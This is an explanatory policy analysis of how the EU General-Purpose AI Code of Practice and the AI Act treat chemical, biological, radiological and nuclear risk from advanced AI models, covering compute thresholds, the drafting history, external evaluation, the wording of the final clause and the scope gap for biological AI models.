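# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

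## The AI Act and the terms the Code depends on

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Independent experts wrote the Code in three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The first two are open to any provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission writes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". A company that signs this chapter commits to assessing four named risks for each of those models. The first is that a model enables attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological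 or nuclear (CBRN) materials.

Most of the Code's vocabulary comes from the Act, and so does whatever legal weight the Code has.

### CBRN misuse, and why the law reaches providers

CBRN misuse of a model means using it to get closer to making, obtaining or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model provides knowledge and guidance, not material or equipment. It can explain things at the person's level, answer follow-up questions and help with a step that has gone wrong. This may help a novice a good deal but an expert only a little. People who test models therefore speak of uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available to them.

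Criminal law already applies to people who make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though often only after the damage is done. The AI Act adds duties for the model's provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models defines a provider as an entity that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Companies outside the EU also count as providers if they offer the model in the EU.

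The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify this by the provider's place in the supply chain. Other companies build many products on one model, and they cannot meet their own obligations without understanding it. This argument is sound, but it applies equally to customer-service chatbots and weapons. *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives a reason closer to CBRN. (Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles; they guide interpretation but create no duties by themselves.) The recital lists factors that influence systemic risk, including the model's access to tools, its security, how it is released and distributed, and whether its guardrails could be removed. Providers settle most of these things before release. A company that builds on the model often has no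 version without safeguards to test, so it is badly placed to find out what the model could do if misused.

### General-purpose AI models

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems, regardless of how it reaches the market. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before release.

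Because "significant generality" can't be measured directly, the European Commission uses a rule of thumb based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on a large body of data. A model below the threshold can still count if it is unusually versatile, and a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count because it does only one narrow task.

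The Commission's examples of out-of-scope models include one trained on 10^24 FLOP specifically to simulate weather or physical systems and unable to generate language or images. By the same reasoning, a biological AI model, one trained mainly on protein or genome sequences for biological tasks, would usually be out of scope too, however useful its output might be to someone with bad intentions. The Act classifies models by the breadth of their capabilities, which may be the wrong criterion for some CBRN risks.

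Most people and companies that later modify a model also have no provider obligations. According to the European Commission, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Weakening a model's safeguards can take far less than that, so a person who does this to an openly released model will not normally become a provider. Managing this risk therefore depends mostly on the original developer's assessment before release.

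### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

The rules that concern CBRN apply to only a small group of general-purpose models, identified by two definitions. Article 3(64), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the full definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

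A CBRN attack plainly fits the words about public health and security. The condition about spreading along the value chain is harder to apply, because a lone attacker with one account doesn't spread anything along that chain. The natural reading is that the condition refers to the dangerous capability, which spreads to every product that contains the model.

The definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative to the best models on record. It does not set a level of chemical or biological knowledge at which a model becomes dangerous. But a model that could help someone make progress towards a weapon in 2025 can still give the same help in 2027, when it is no longer among the best.

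### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition, a general-purpose AI model with high-impact capabilities is classed as a model with systemic risk (a systemic-risk model). In practice the Act relies on a compute threshold, and a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This is a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that training at this level cost tens of millions of euros. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold.

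The 10^25 FLOP threshold partly fixes the problem with the relative definition. A model's training compute does not fall as the model ages, so a model above the threshold keeps its systemic-risk status unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts an argument that the model is harmless.

It does less about the opposite error, where a capable model falls below the threshold. As training methods improve, such a model may be able to do what once took far more compute. Article 51 gives the Commission two ways to respond. The Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. It can also designate an individual model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act. As of 27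 July 2026, the Act's text still has the original figure of 10^25.

Compute is a crude measure of CBRN risk. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it does not measure what a model learned or how well its safeguards work. But a provider can calculate it early and a regulator can check it, so it is a defensible way to choose which models to examine closely. Whether a model is above or below the threshold does not establish whether it poses a weapons risk.

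### The duty to notify

A provider whose model meets the condition must tell the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition, the two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. It is often known beforehand because training a large model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, as another explanatory paragraph notes (*Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy). The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it is finished.

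The provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If a provider does not report a model, the Commission may still designate it after discovering it by other means. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

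### The four duties of Article 55

Providers of systemic-risk models owe everything that other general-purpose providers owe, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, and four things more. The European Commission summarises them as follows:

- Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and the provider must document the results.
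- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether these lie in the development of the model, its release or its use.
- Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

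The cybersecurity duty bears on chemical and biological weapons risk because a thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the provider's filters and monitoring, and the provider's other precautions then have little effect. The duty also applies to open-source developers whose models pose systemic risk. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but only for models without systemic risk.

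None of the four duties mentions CBRN. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not itself specify which risks or how thoroughly to assess them. In July 2025, CSET criticized the Act as "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out the requirements.

### Recital 110

The Act directly addresses CBRN risk from these models in only one clause of recital 110. The clause is part of a list of dangers that "international approaches" had so far identified as needing attention. CBRN risks come after deliberate misuse and loss of control, and before offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, bias and disinformation. The concern in the recital is that models could lower "barriers to entry", for instance for people who want to design, develop, obtain or use weapons.

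The phrase about barriers to entry shaped much of what came later. It frames the risk in terms of access, meaning how many more people could attempt something that has so far needed rare skills. It comes with no evidence that any model had lowered a barrier by 2024, and no figure for how much lowering would be too much. The Code's drafters had to turn this reason for concern into something a company could test, and they wrote the final CBRN wording of July 2025.

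### The legal status of the Code

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice to connect general duties to daily work. The Code creates no obligations of its own. Its stated purpose, quoted in the law firm Paul, Weiss's *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, is to guide providers in meeting existing obligations "without creating new ones". Signing is voluntary, and under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signatures a provider may join or withdraw at any time. It may also leave out a chapter, but then it cannot use the Code to help show compliance on that subject.

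On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, also confirmed that the Code is adequate. Signatories can therefore point to the Code to show the AI Office how they comply.

By its own terms, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* lists this among its key takeaways for clients. A company could follow the CBRN measures to the letter and still, in principle, be found to have broken Article 55. CSET wrote that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply. However, activeMind.legal's *Article 55* shows that Article 55(2)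 uses that term for European harmonised standards, the EU's formal technical norms, which give companies stronger protection than the Code does.

Signing the Code still has practical advantages. For signatories, the European Commission will focus on monitoring whether they keep to the Code. A company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the Code's, and it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies whether or not a company signs.

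### Dates of application

The Act's obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, through fines or other means, until a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market, including GPT-4 and the other three models that CSET named, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not move that deadline. The copy of *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which marks the amendments, has new wording on high-risk AI systems and a new paragraph on synthetic content, but keeps the 2027 date for general-purpose models.

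| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code. |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55, begin to apply to new models. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers begin. |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. |

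## Drafting the Code, November 2024 to July 2025: how CBRN became a mandatory risk

CBRN risk was already in recital 110 when work on the Code began. The drafters had to decide whether every signatory must assess it, how to word it, and how much of the checking outsiders should do. CBRN was among the mandatory risks by the second draft and remained one, though the wording and the outside checks changed much more.

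### The drafters and the timetable

The AI Office invited organisations and experts to take part on 30 July 2024, according to the European Commission's page on the process, and appointed chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. It chose them for expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests, as they explain in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright. The other three groups wrote the safety chapter:

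- Risk assessment: Matthias Samwald (chair), with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl.
- Technical mitigation: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (chair), with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar.
- Governance: the former MEP Marietje Schaake (chair), with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

Nearly a thousand stakeholders joined the working-group meetings on the first draft, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI* (2024). Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies these workshops by saying that the Code is mainly addressed to providers. The AI Office promised to share minutes with all participants, but the companies still had a channel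 to the drafters that civil society groups lacked.

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research centre. Participants had two weeks to comment. The feedback form, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), allowed 2,000 characters per answer on transparency and copyright but only 500, or about eighty words, on the list of systemic risks and how to assess them. Participants could also upload documents.

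The AI Office received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Comments closed on 15 January 2025 for the second draft and on 30 March for the third. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final version, and the Commission missed it by almost ten weeks.

### The CBRN wording and the list of mandatory risks

The first draft already had a taxonomy of systemic risks, and participants could use the feedback form to propose additions. The table compares the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* with the third draft and the final text in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

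| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model might enable | CBRN "weapons attacks" | CBRN "attacks or accidents" | CBRN "attacks or accidents" |
| How it might contribute | For example, by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors | Significantly lowering those barriers, or increasing the potential impact | Significantly lowering those barriers, or *significantly* increasing the potential impact |
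| Stages covered | Development, design, acquisition and use of weapons | The same four stages | Also release and distribution, and "related weapons or materials" |
| Legitimate research | A note in the entry protects it | No note | No note in the entry; a recital supports safeguards that spare useful biomedical capabilities |
| All mandatory risks, in order | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

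The third draft made the biggest changes to the CBRN entry. It added accidents, which need no malicious actor, and greater impact, which covers a person who could already attack but could now do more harm. It also cut the words "for example". The third draft's glossary defines whatever follows "including" as the minimum that a term requires. Signatories therefore had to consider both lower barriers and greater impact, whereas the second draft had given lower barriers as an example.

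The drafters cut the list of mandatory risks from five to four by removing large-scale illegal discrimination. Discrimination moved to a second list of risks, which a company would take up only where it could reasonably foresee them and they were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters wrote that they had narrowed the mandatory list to risks specific to such capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious but better handled by other parts of the Act or by other laws, such as the EU's data protection and online platform rules. CBRN meets this test more easily than discrimination does, because a model has to be fairly capable to be much use to someone trying to make a weapon, while even a weak model can be biased.

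"Loss of human oversight" changed back to its original label, "loss of control", after stakeholders said the original was clearer. More detail was also added to the entry on models that carry out AI research by themselves. No new category was added after the second draft. CBRN moved from second place to first in the final text, but the order has no legal effect because signatories must assess all four risks.

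The drafters' change notes on the third draft's risk list mention no objection to CBRN's place on it. This is weak evidence of agreement, since the AI Office kept individual responses confidential and the notes only summarise them. But the notes do report disputes over much smaller matters, including the label for loss of control, so they would probably have mentioned a serious campaign against CBRN.

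### International approaches

The Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account, and the drafters made alignment with them a guiding principle from the first draft on. In the second draft, they turned this principle into something close to a test by saying that a risk should be sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks. They gave four examples of such frameworks: the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries had agreed for AI developers; the interim international scientific report on advanced AI; the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI; and an OECD paper on future AI risks and benefits.

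The three practical considerations in the European Commission's second draft were recognition abroad, whether a provider could meaningfully assess the risk, and whether existing work by companies or scientists had shown that at least parts of it were assessable. The draft doesn't apply these considerations to each risk, but they help explain why CBRN fitted so easily. A company can test a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology before release, whereas it is harder to test for, say, a slow change in public debate.

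The drafters deleted all three considerations from the third draft, reasoning that they might change and might depend on a company's circumstances. In the final text, "international approaches" returned as a clause in the introduction to the four mandatory risks, with references to Article 56(1) and recital 110 but without the four documents. This makes the argument for CBRN somewhat circular, because the Code lists it partly on the basis of international approaches as described in the recital, and the recital lists it because international approaches had identified it. The final text also bases the list on the type, nature and sources of each risk, but gives no evidence of how much a model had helped anyone towards a weapon.

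### Performance indicators

The drafters originally planned to include performance indicators "where relevant" in the final Code, according to the official notice reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. These indicators would have given the AI Office numbers for checking whether a company had carried out a measure. The feedback form asked participants to suggest an indicator for each measure.

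The second draft had provisional metrics. One was the share of commitments for which a company's Framework, its standing document on managing systemic risk, set out procedures. Another was the share of identified risks for which the company had defined and explained an unacceptable level. The target for both was 100%, but a company could have met both targets while setting its unacceptable level of risk from biological weapons far too high.

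The third draft had no indicators, and the drafters told stakeholders not to expect any in the final Code. Their main reason was specification gaming, which means meeting a numerical target without achieving its purpose. They had also considered counting the engineering hours spent on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full capability during a test, but concluded that this suited few providers and would not be sufficient. Some stakeholders had read the indicators as compulsory, but the drafters said they had never intended this.

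The European Commission's third draft replaced them with "systemic risk indicators". Signatories would use best efforts to express each mandatory risk, including CBRN, as a quantitative measure of how close a model was to the next risk tier. This is better for CBRN because it measures the model's danger rather than the completeness of the paperwork. But each company would choose its own measure, so the AI Office might have trouble comparing results across companies.

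### The survey of 76 experts

In late 2024 there was little evidence about which safeguards worked best, so researchers asked experts for their opinions. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey aimed directly at the Act's systemic risks. They reported it in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, dated 14 November, the day the first draft of the Code came out. They drew up a list of measures from the literature, refined it with 15 participants at a workshop in California, and ended with 27. They then contacted 303 experts, of whom 76 responded.

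Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce each of four risks, on a five-point scale. They could also mark a measure as infeasible, and they picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination. The fourfold division came from recital 110, and CBRN shared its category with other serious risks to public health and safety. These measures came out strongest:

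| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective (range across the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
| External assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |

Nearly two-thirds of respondents put third-party audits in their top ten. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. In their comments, experts compared incident reporting to the system used in aviation and wanted it to cover near misses. Several distrusted companies' self-assessments because a company has a commercial interest in releasing its model. Others pointed out that outside auditors had no standard methods to follow.

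The ratings reflect the opinions of a fairly small group, not evidence of what had worked. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them, which excludes most of the ways a measure can fail in practice. Only a quarter of those invited replied. People from industry, who are best placed to judge feasibility, made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of respondents. Twelve respondents (15.8%) were CBRN specialists, and the published ratings for CBRN combine their answers with those of experts on bias and elections.

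The paper's lead author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author, was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency and copyright group. The paper states that the work began before Bommasani's involvement in the Code and was unrelated to it.

The survey's three leading measures all have counterparts in the Code, but the survey may not be the reason, since Article 55 already required incident reporting and risk assessment. The drafters had more freedom to shape outside evaluation, which stakeholders argued over at length.

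### Independent external evaluation

The second draft had a separate commitment on external risk assessment. Stakeholders complained that it was vague about the expertise, access and time that outside assessors would need, and some said there weren't yet enough mature organisations to do the work. Others worried about assessors who would not agree to protect trade secrets, or objected to the AI Office being a possible assessor.

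The drafters partly accommodated most of these objections. Under the third draft, signatories would need outside assessors for every systemic risk they had identified, including CBRN, before releasing a model. This duty would start only on 2 November 2025, to give signatories time to find assessors. They could choose among qualified assessors and reject any who refused to keep commercial information confidential. They could also skip the outside assessment if the new model was derived from a safe one or was at least as safe as a comparable model already on the market.

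A more important concession for CBRN let companies release a model without an outside assessment if they had looked for a qualified assessor and found none. They had to count the missing assessment as extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk was acceptable. Assessors had to know both the risk domain and how to test models, and few people are likely to know both for biological weapons. The exception could therefore have applied most often where an outside opinion was most valuable.

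The third draft also provided for outside research on models after their release. Signatories would give researchers free access, including to versions without some of the safeguards, and would not retaliate against those who followed agreed rules. The wording in the second draft had been "non-restrictive access to deployed models". After objections, the drafters specified that API access was enough and that companies could set stricter criteria for sensitive versions.

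The final European Commission chapter keeps almost word for word the third draft's definition of independence, under which an assessor must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. But external evaluation no longer has its own commitment, and its detailed terms are in an appendix.

### Objections to the burden

The change notes usually attribute objections only to "stakeholders", but they name providers when the objection is about paperwork. Providers thought the second draft's regular checks on whether a company was following its Framework, and whether the Framework was still adequate, would be too burdensome for the safety they added. The drafters dropped the check on adherence and kept the review of adequacy, to be done yearly or sooner if something important changed. They also replaced a fixed re-evaluation of models every six months with reviews triggered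 by events.

Testing became lighter for weaker models as well. If a simple but rigorous test showed beyond reasonable doubt that a model could not produce a given level of risk, the company would not have to run more elaborate tests for that level. For example, if a model knew very little biology, the company would not need a costly study of how much it helps human novices. This seems reasonable, provided the simple test is hard enough.

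The third draft also reduced public reporting. The second draft had called for companies to publish redacted versions of their Frameworks and reports in every case, but the third called for this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk. The drafters said they made the change to align the Code more closely with the Act.

Some changes added to the companies' obligations. Stakeholders broadly agreed that incident reporting was important, and many thought 12 months was too short a time to keep the records, so the drafters extended it to 36 months. They also added a modest commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the AI Office, because the EU's whistleblower directive does not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees.

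When the Commission published the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter added their own statement. They called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They had written it for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to keep the strictest duties for the most advanced models, to review the chapter about every two years with emergency updates in rare cases, and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

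## The final CBRN clause of July 2025: what it covers and what it leaves out

The final CBRN entry is two sentences in Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The first names risks from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents". The second adds that a model might make these significantly easier to attempt, or significantly more harmful, at any stage from designing a weapon or material to using it. A signatory's tests, risk tiers and reports on CBRN all depend on how it reads the entry. The entry applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and most AI models built for biology probably don't qualify as general-purpose under guidelines the Commission issued the same month.

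### The wording, phrase by phrase

"Enabling" refers to what a model makes possible, so the risk exists before anyone has misused the model. Under recital (i) of the chapter, signatories interpret unclear parts of the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm, so a small chance of an epidemic can matter more than a larger chance of a single poisoning.

"Attacks or accidents" covers, for example, an experiment that goes wrong after a researcher follows a model's advice. The wording on barriers to entry mentions only malicious actors, but the opening sentence covers accidents, and the wording on impact arguably does too, since it doesn't name any kind of person. Because "including" sets only a minimum, a CBRN risk that involves neither lower barriers nor greater impact can still count.

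A signatory that tests only whether beginners do better with its model is mostly assessing the risk from lower barriers. It leaves the risk of greater impact largely untested, because that risk mostly concerns people who are already capable.

The entry lists six stages: design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. It omits production, but "development" presumably covers it, since under recital (i) the chapter should be read in a way that serves its purpose. Because the entry also refers to "materials", it covers help with obtaining a toxic chemical or a radioactive source even if nobody builds a finished weapon.

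The clause does not cover conventional weapons. Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk, mentions CBRN capabilities together with "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities", but Appendix 1.4 does not repeat those words. A signatory worried about explosives would have to identify that risk for itself. The Next Web's report on the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers listed the same four risks but shortened CBRN to "bio-attacks", which leaves out most of what a signatory has to consider.

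### "Significantly", compared with what?

"Significantly" appears twice in the CBRN entry, and the glossary does not define it. The entry also gives no baseline. A signatory could compare its model with a person using textbooks and a search engine, or with a person using the AI models already on the market, and the choice can determine whether the model's effect counts as significant. If every company compares its new model with last year's models, each release may add too little help to look significant, even though the total over several years could be large. If the baseline is a world without AI models, almost any capable model may count, including one that adds nothing to what existing models offer.

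Elsewhere the Code uses other models as a baseline. For example, a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The CBRN entry has no equivalent rule, so each signatory has to choose a baseline and defend it to the AI Office.

The line between general knowledge and real help is just as unclear. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, looks at the documents in which companies describe how a model should behave. GovAI points out that a rule against helping to construct CBRN weapons does not settle whether the model may give general facts about them, and suggests that principles on the specified risks may deserve more detail than others. The drafters could have named a baseline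 for "significantly", though they could hardly have set a number that suited both nerve agents and nuclear material.

### What "specified" status changes

For most systemic risks, a signatory must first decide whether its model poses them. Under Measure 2.1, the signatory lists risks from the five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It considers research, information about its own and similar models, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic and stem from the model.

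Measure 2.1(2) exempts the four specified risks from this selection and treats them as identified for every systemic-risk model, whatever the provider might have concluded from its own analysis.

A provider considering major accidents, one of the examples in Appendix 1.1, might conclude that much weaker models could also contribute to an industrial accident, and drop the risk because it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It could not drop CBRN risk this way, even if it had tried to remove all the chemistry and biology from its training data. It would still have to write scenarios for how the harm might happen, analyse the risk and decide whether it was acceptable.

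Specified status also limits how a company makes that last decision. Measure 4.1 requires the company to define systemic risk tiers for CBRN. These are measurable levels of model capability, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. For risks that signatories identify themselves, they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The tier requirement stops a company from relying on a general assurance that CBRN risk is low, but the company still chooses where to set the tiers.

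A signatory may find after proper analysis that its systemic-risk model adds very little CBRN risk, and recital (c) allows the depth of scrutiny to match the risk. The clause's main effect is that a company that thinks CBRN is irrelevant to its model has to show this through the assessment instead of skipping it.

### Why CBRN fits the Code's idea of systemic risk

Appendix 1.2 lists three essential and six contributing characteristics of systemic risk. The essential ones repeat the Act's definition of the term, and the contributing ones better explain why CBRN is on the list.

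| Contributing characteristic | How CBRN risk fits |
|---|---|
| Grows with model capability | Well: better advice can help with harder steps. |
| Grows with the model's reach | Partly: more users make misuse likelier, but one determined user may be enough. |
| Can materialise rapidly | Well for a chemical release; an epidemic may take longer to notice. |
| Can set off other risks or chain reactions | Well: an epidemic can overwhelm hospitals and disrupt trade. |
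| Hard or impossible to reverse | Very well: deaths are permanent and contamination can last for decades. |
| A few actors can cause disproportionate harm | Very well: this is the main reason for treating such weapons as a special class. |

A contagious disease can spread far beyond where it was released, while most chemical attacks do their damage locally. The Code puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under one heading and contains no instruction to weigh them differently. A company could reasonably set separate risk tiers for them, since a model may be much better at one field than another.

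It is harder to show that CBRN risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires, because the threshold for those capabilities rises as the best models improve, while the knowledge needed for a given weapon stays roughly the same. Signatories don't have to resolve this problem, because the Code already specifies CBRN as a systemic risk.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk. Knowledge of weapons is one, and others relevant to CBRN are the abilities to plan over long periods, work autonomously, use tools and control physical systems. The list also includes factors from recital 110, such as how the company releases the model, and adds how many people might want to misuse it and how capable they are. Two models with identical scores on a biology test could therefore pose quite different risks if one can be downloaded and the other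 is available only through a monitored service.

### Recital (f) and useful biology

Much of the biology that could help an attacker also helps doctors and vaccine researchers. Making a model refuse every question about dangerous viruses is the simplest safeguard, but it would turn away many people with good reasons to ask. Recital (f) encourages signatories to develop more targeted methods, and gives the example of reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". It acknowledges that these methods take more technical effort than blunt ones.

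The recital does not exempt medical or scientific uses, so a signatory cannot justify releasing a model with unacceptable CBRN risk by pointing to its value for drug discovery. The word "unduly" also implies that some loss of useful capability is acceptable. The recital does support a company that has invested in a narrower safeguard and wants the AI Office to treat it as progress rather than a loophole.

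The next recital, (g), applies the precautionary principle to risks where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. Under it, signatories should consider how models are developing as well as what they can do now. This suits CBRN, where there is little direct evidence and nobody can test the outcome itself. The two recitals are compatible because a company can take an uncertain risk seriously and still design safeguards that do not restrict ordinary biology.

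### Which models the entry reaches

The chapter's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The CBRN entry therefore does not cover a model that fails either part of that definition, however dangerous it might be. On 18 July 2025, eight days after publishing the Code, the Commission issued guidelines on which models count as general-purpose.

The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two versions and shows that the compute threshold in the final rule of thumb, 10^23 FLOP, is ten times the draft figure. The European Commission raised it after concluding that its examples of smaller models came from universities and non-profits, which had trained them only for research, and were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

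The model must also generate language, as text or audio, or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because it thinks no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. It included image and video models, though it accepts they are usually narrower, because they can produce flexible content for many purposes. "Text" includes computer code and "audio" includes speech. The Commission does not mention protein or DNA sequences.

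The European Commission calls this criterion "not an absolute rule", and in exceptional cases a model that fails it can still qualify as general-purpose if it is general enough. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that concludes from them that its protein model is out of scope can reasonably expect no enforcement action.

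### The argument that biological models escape

The best-known objection comes from Melissa Hopkins, who argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025) that the guidelines leave out the models that could eventually do the most biological harm. Chatbots may increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, while biological AI models could make the worst possible attack or accident more severe, for example by predicting how a disease could become more transmissible. The first danger corresponds closely to the Code's wording on barriers, and the second to its wording on impact. If Hopkins is right, the Code includes a risk that its own scope largely excludes.

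Many of these models are also free to download. Hopkins cites Evo 2, which works with DNA, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Developers cannot withdraw a model from people who already have a copy.

Hopkins proposes two ways for the AI Office to close the gap without new legislation. The Office could read "language" to include the language of proteins or DNA, since the criterion does not specify human language, or it could use the exception for models that show significant generality despite failing the criterion. She wants the Office to settle this in published guidance rather than model by model, because case-by-case decisions could miss several capable models.

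Treating a string of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as language would fit the wording of the Commission's criterion but not its purpose. The Commission chose language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects. Amino acid strings don't let a model explain a contract or write a letter. The argument for including them still has some merit, because the Commission counts computer code as text even though code isn't a human language either.

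Generality is a better argument, and recital 98, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, gives it some support. It says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning without human labels, for instance by predicting missing parts of the data), should count as significantly general. Large protein models can meet that description. The Commission's example of an out-of-scope model of "physical systems" also depends on the model doing only a narrow set of tasks. A model that designs proteins, predicts their structure and describes their function might not be narrow. The Act does not say whether breadth within one science is enough to make a model general.

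Hopkins also argues that biological models can do more in combination than alone, since the output of one can become the input of another. This is a real safety concern but a weaker legal argument, because the Act's definition applies to each model separately.

### Two protein models against the thresholds

The usual test case is ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale that work with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest, so it can be used to design new proteins. According to the launch announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, the largest version has 98 billion parameters and was trained with more than 10^24 FLOP of compute.

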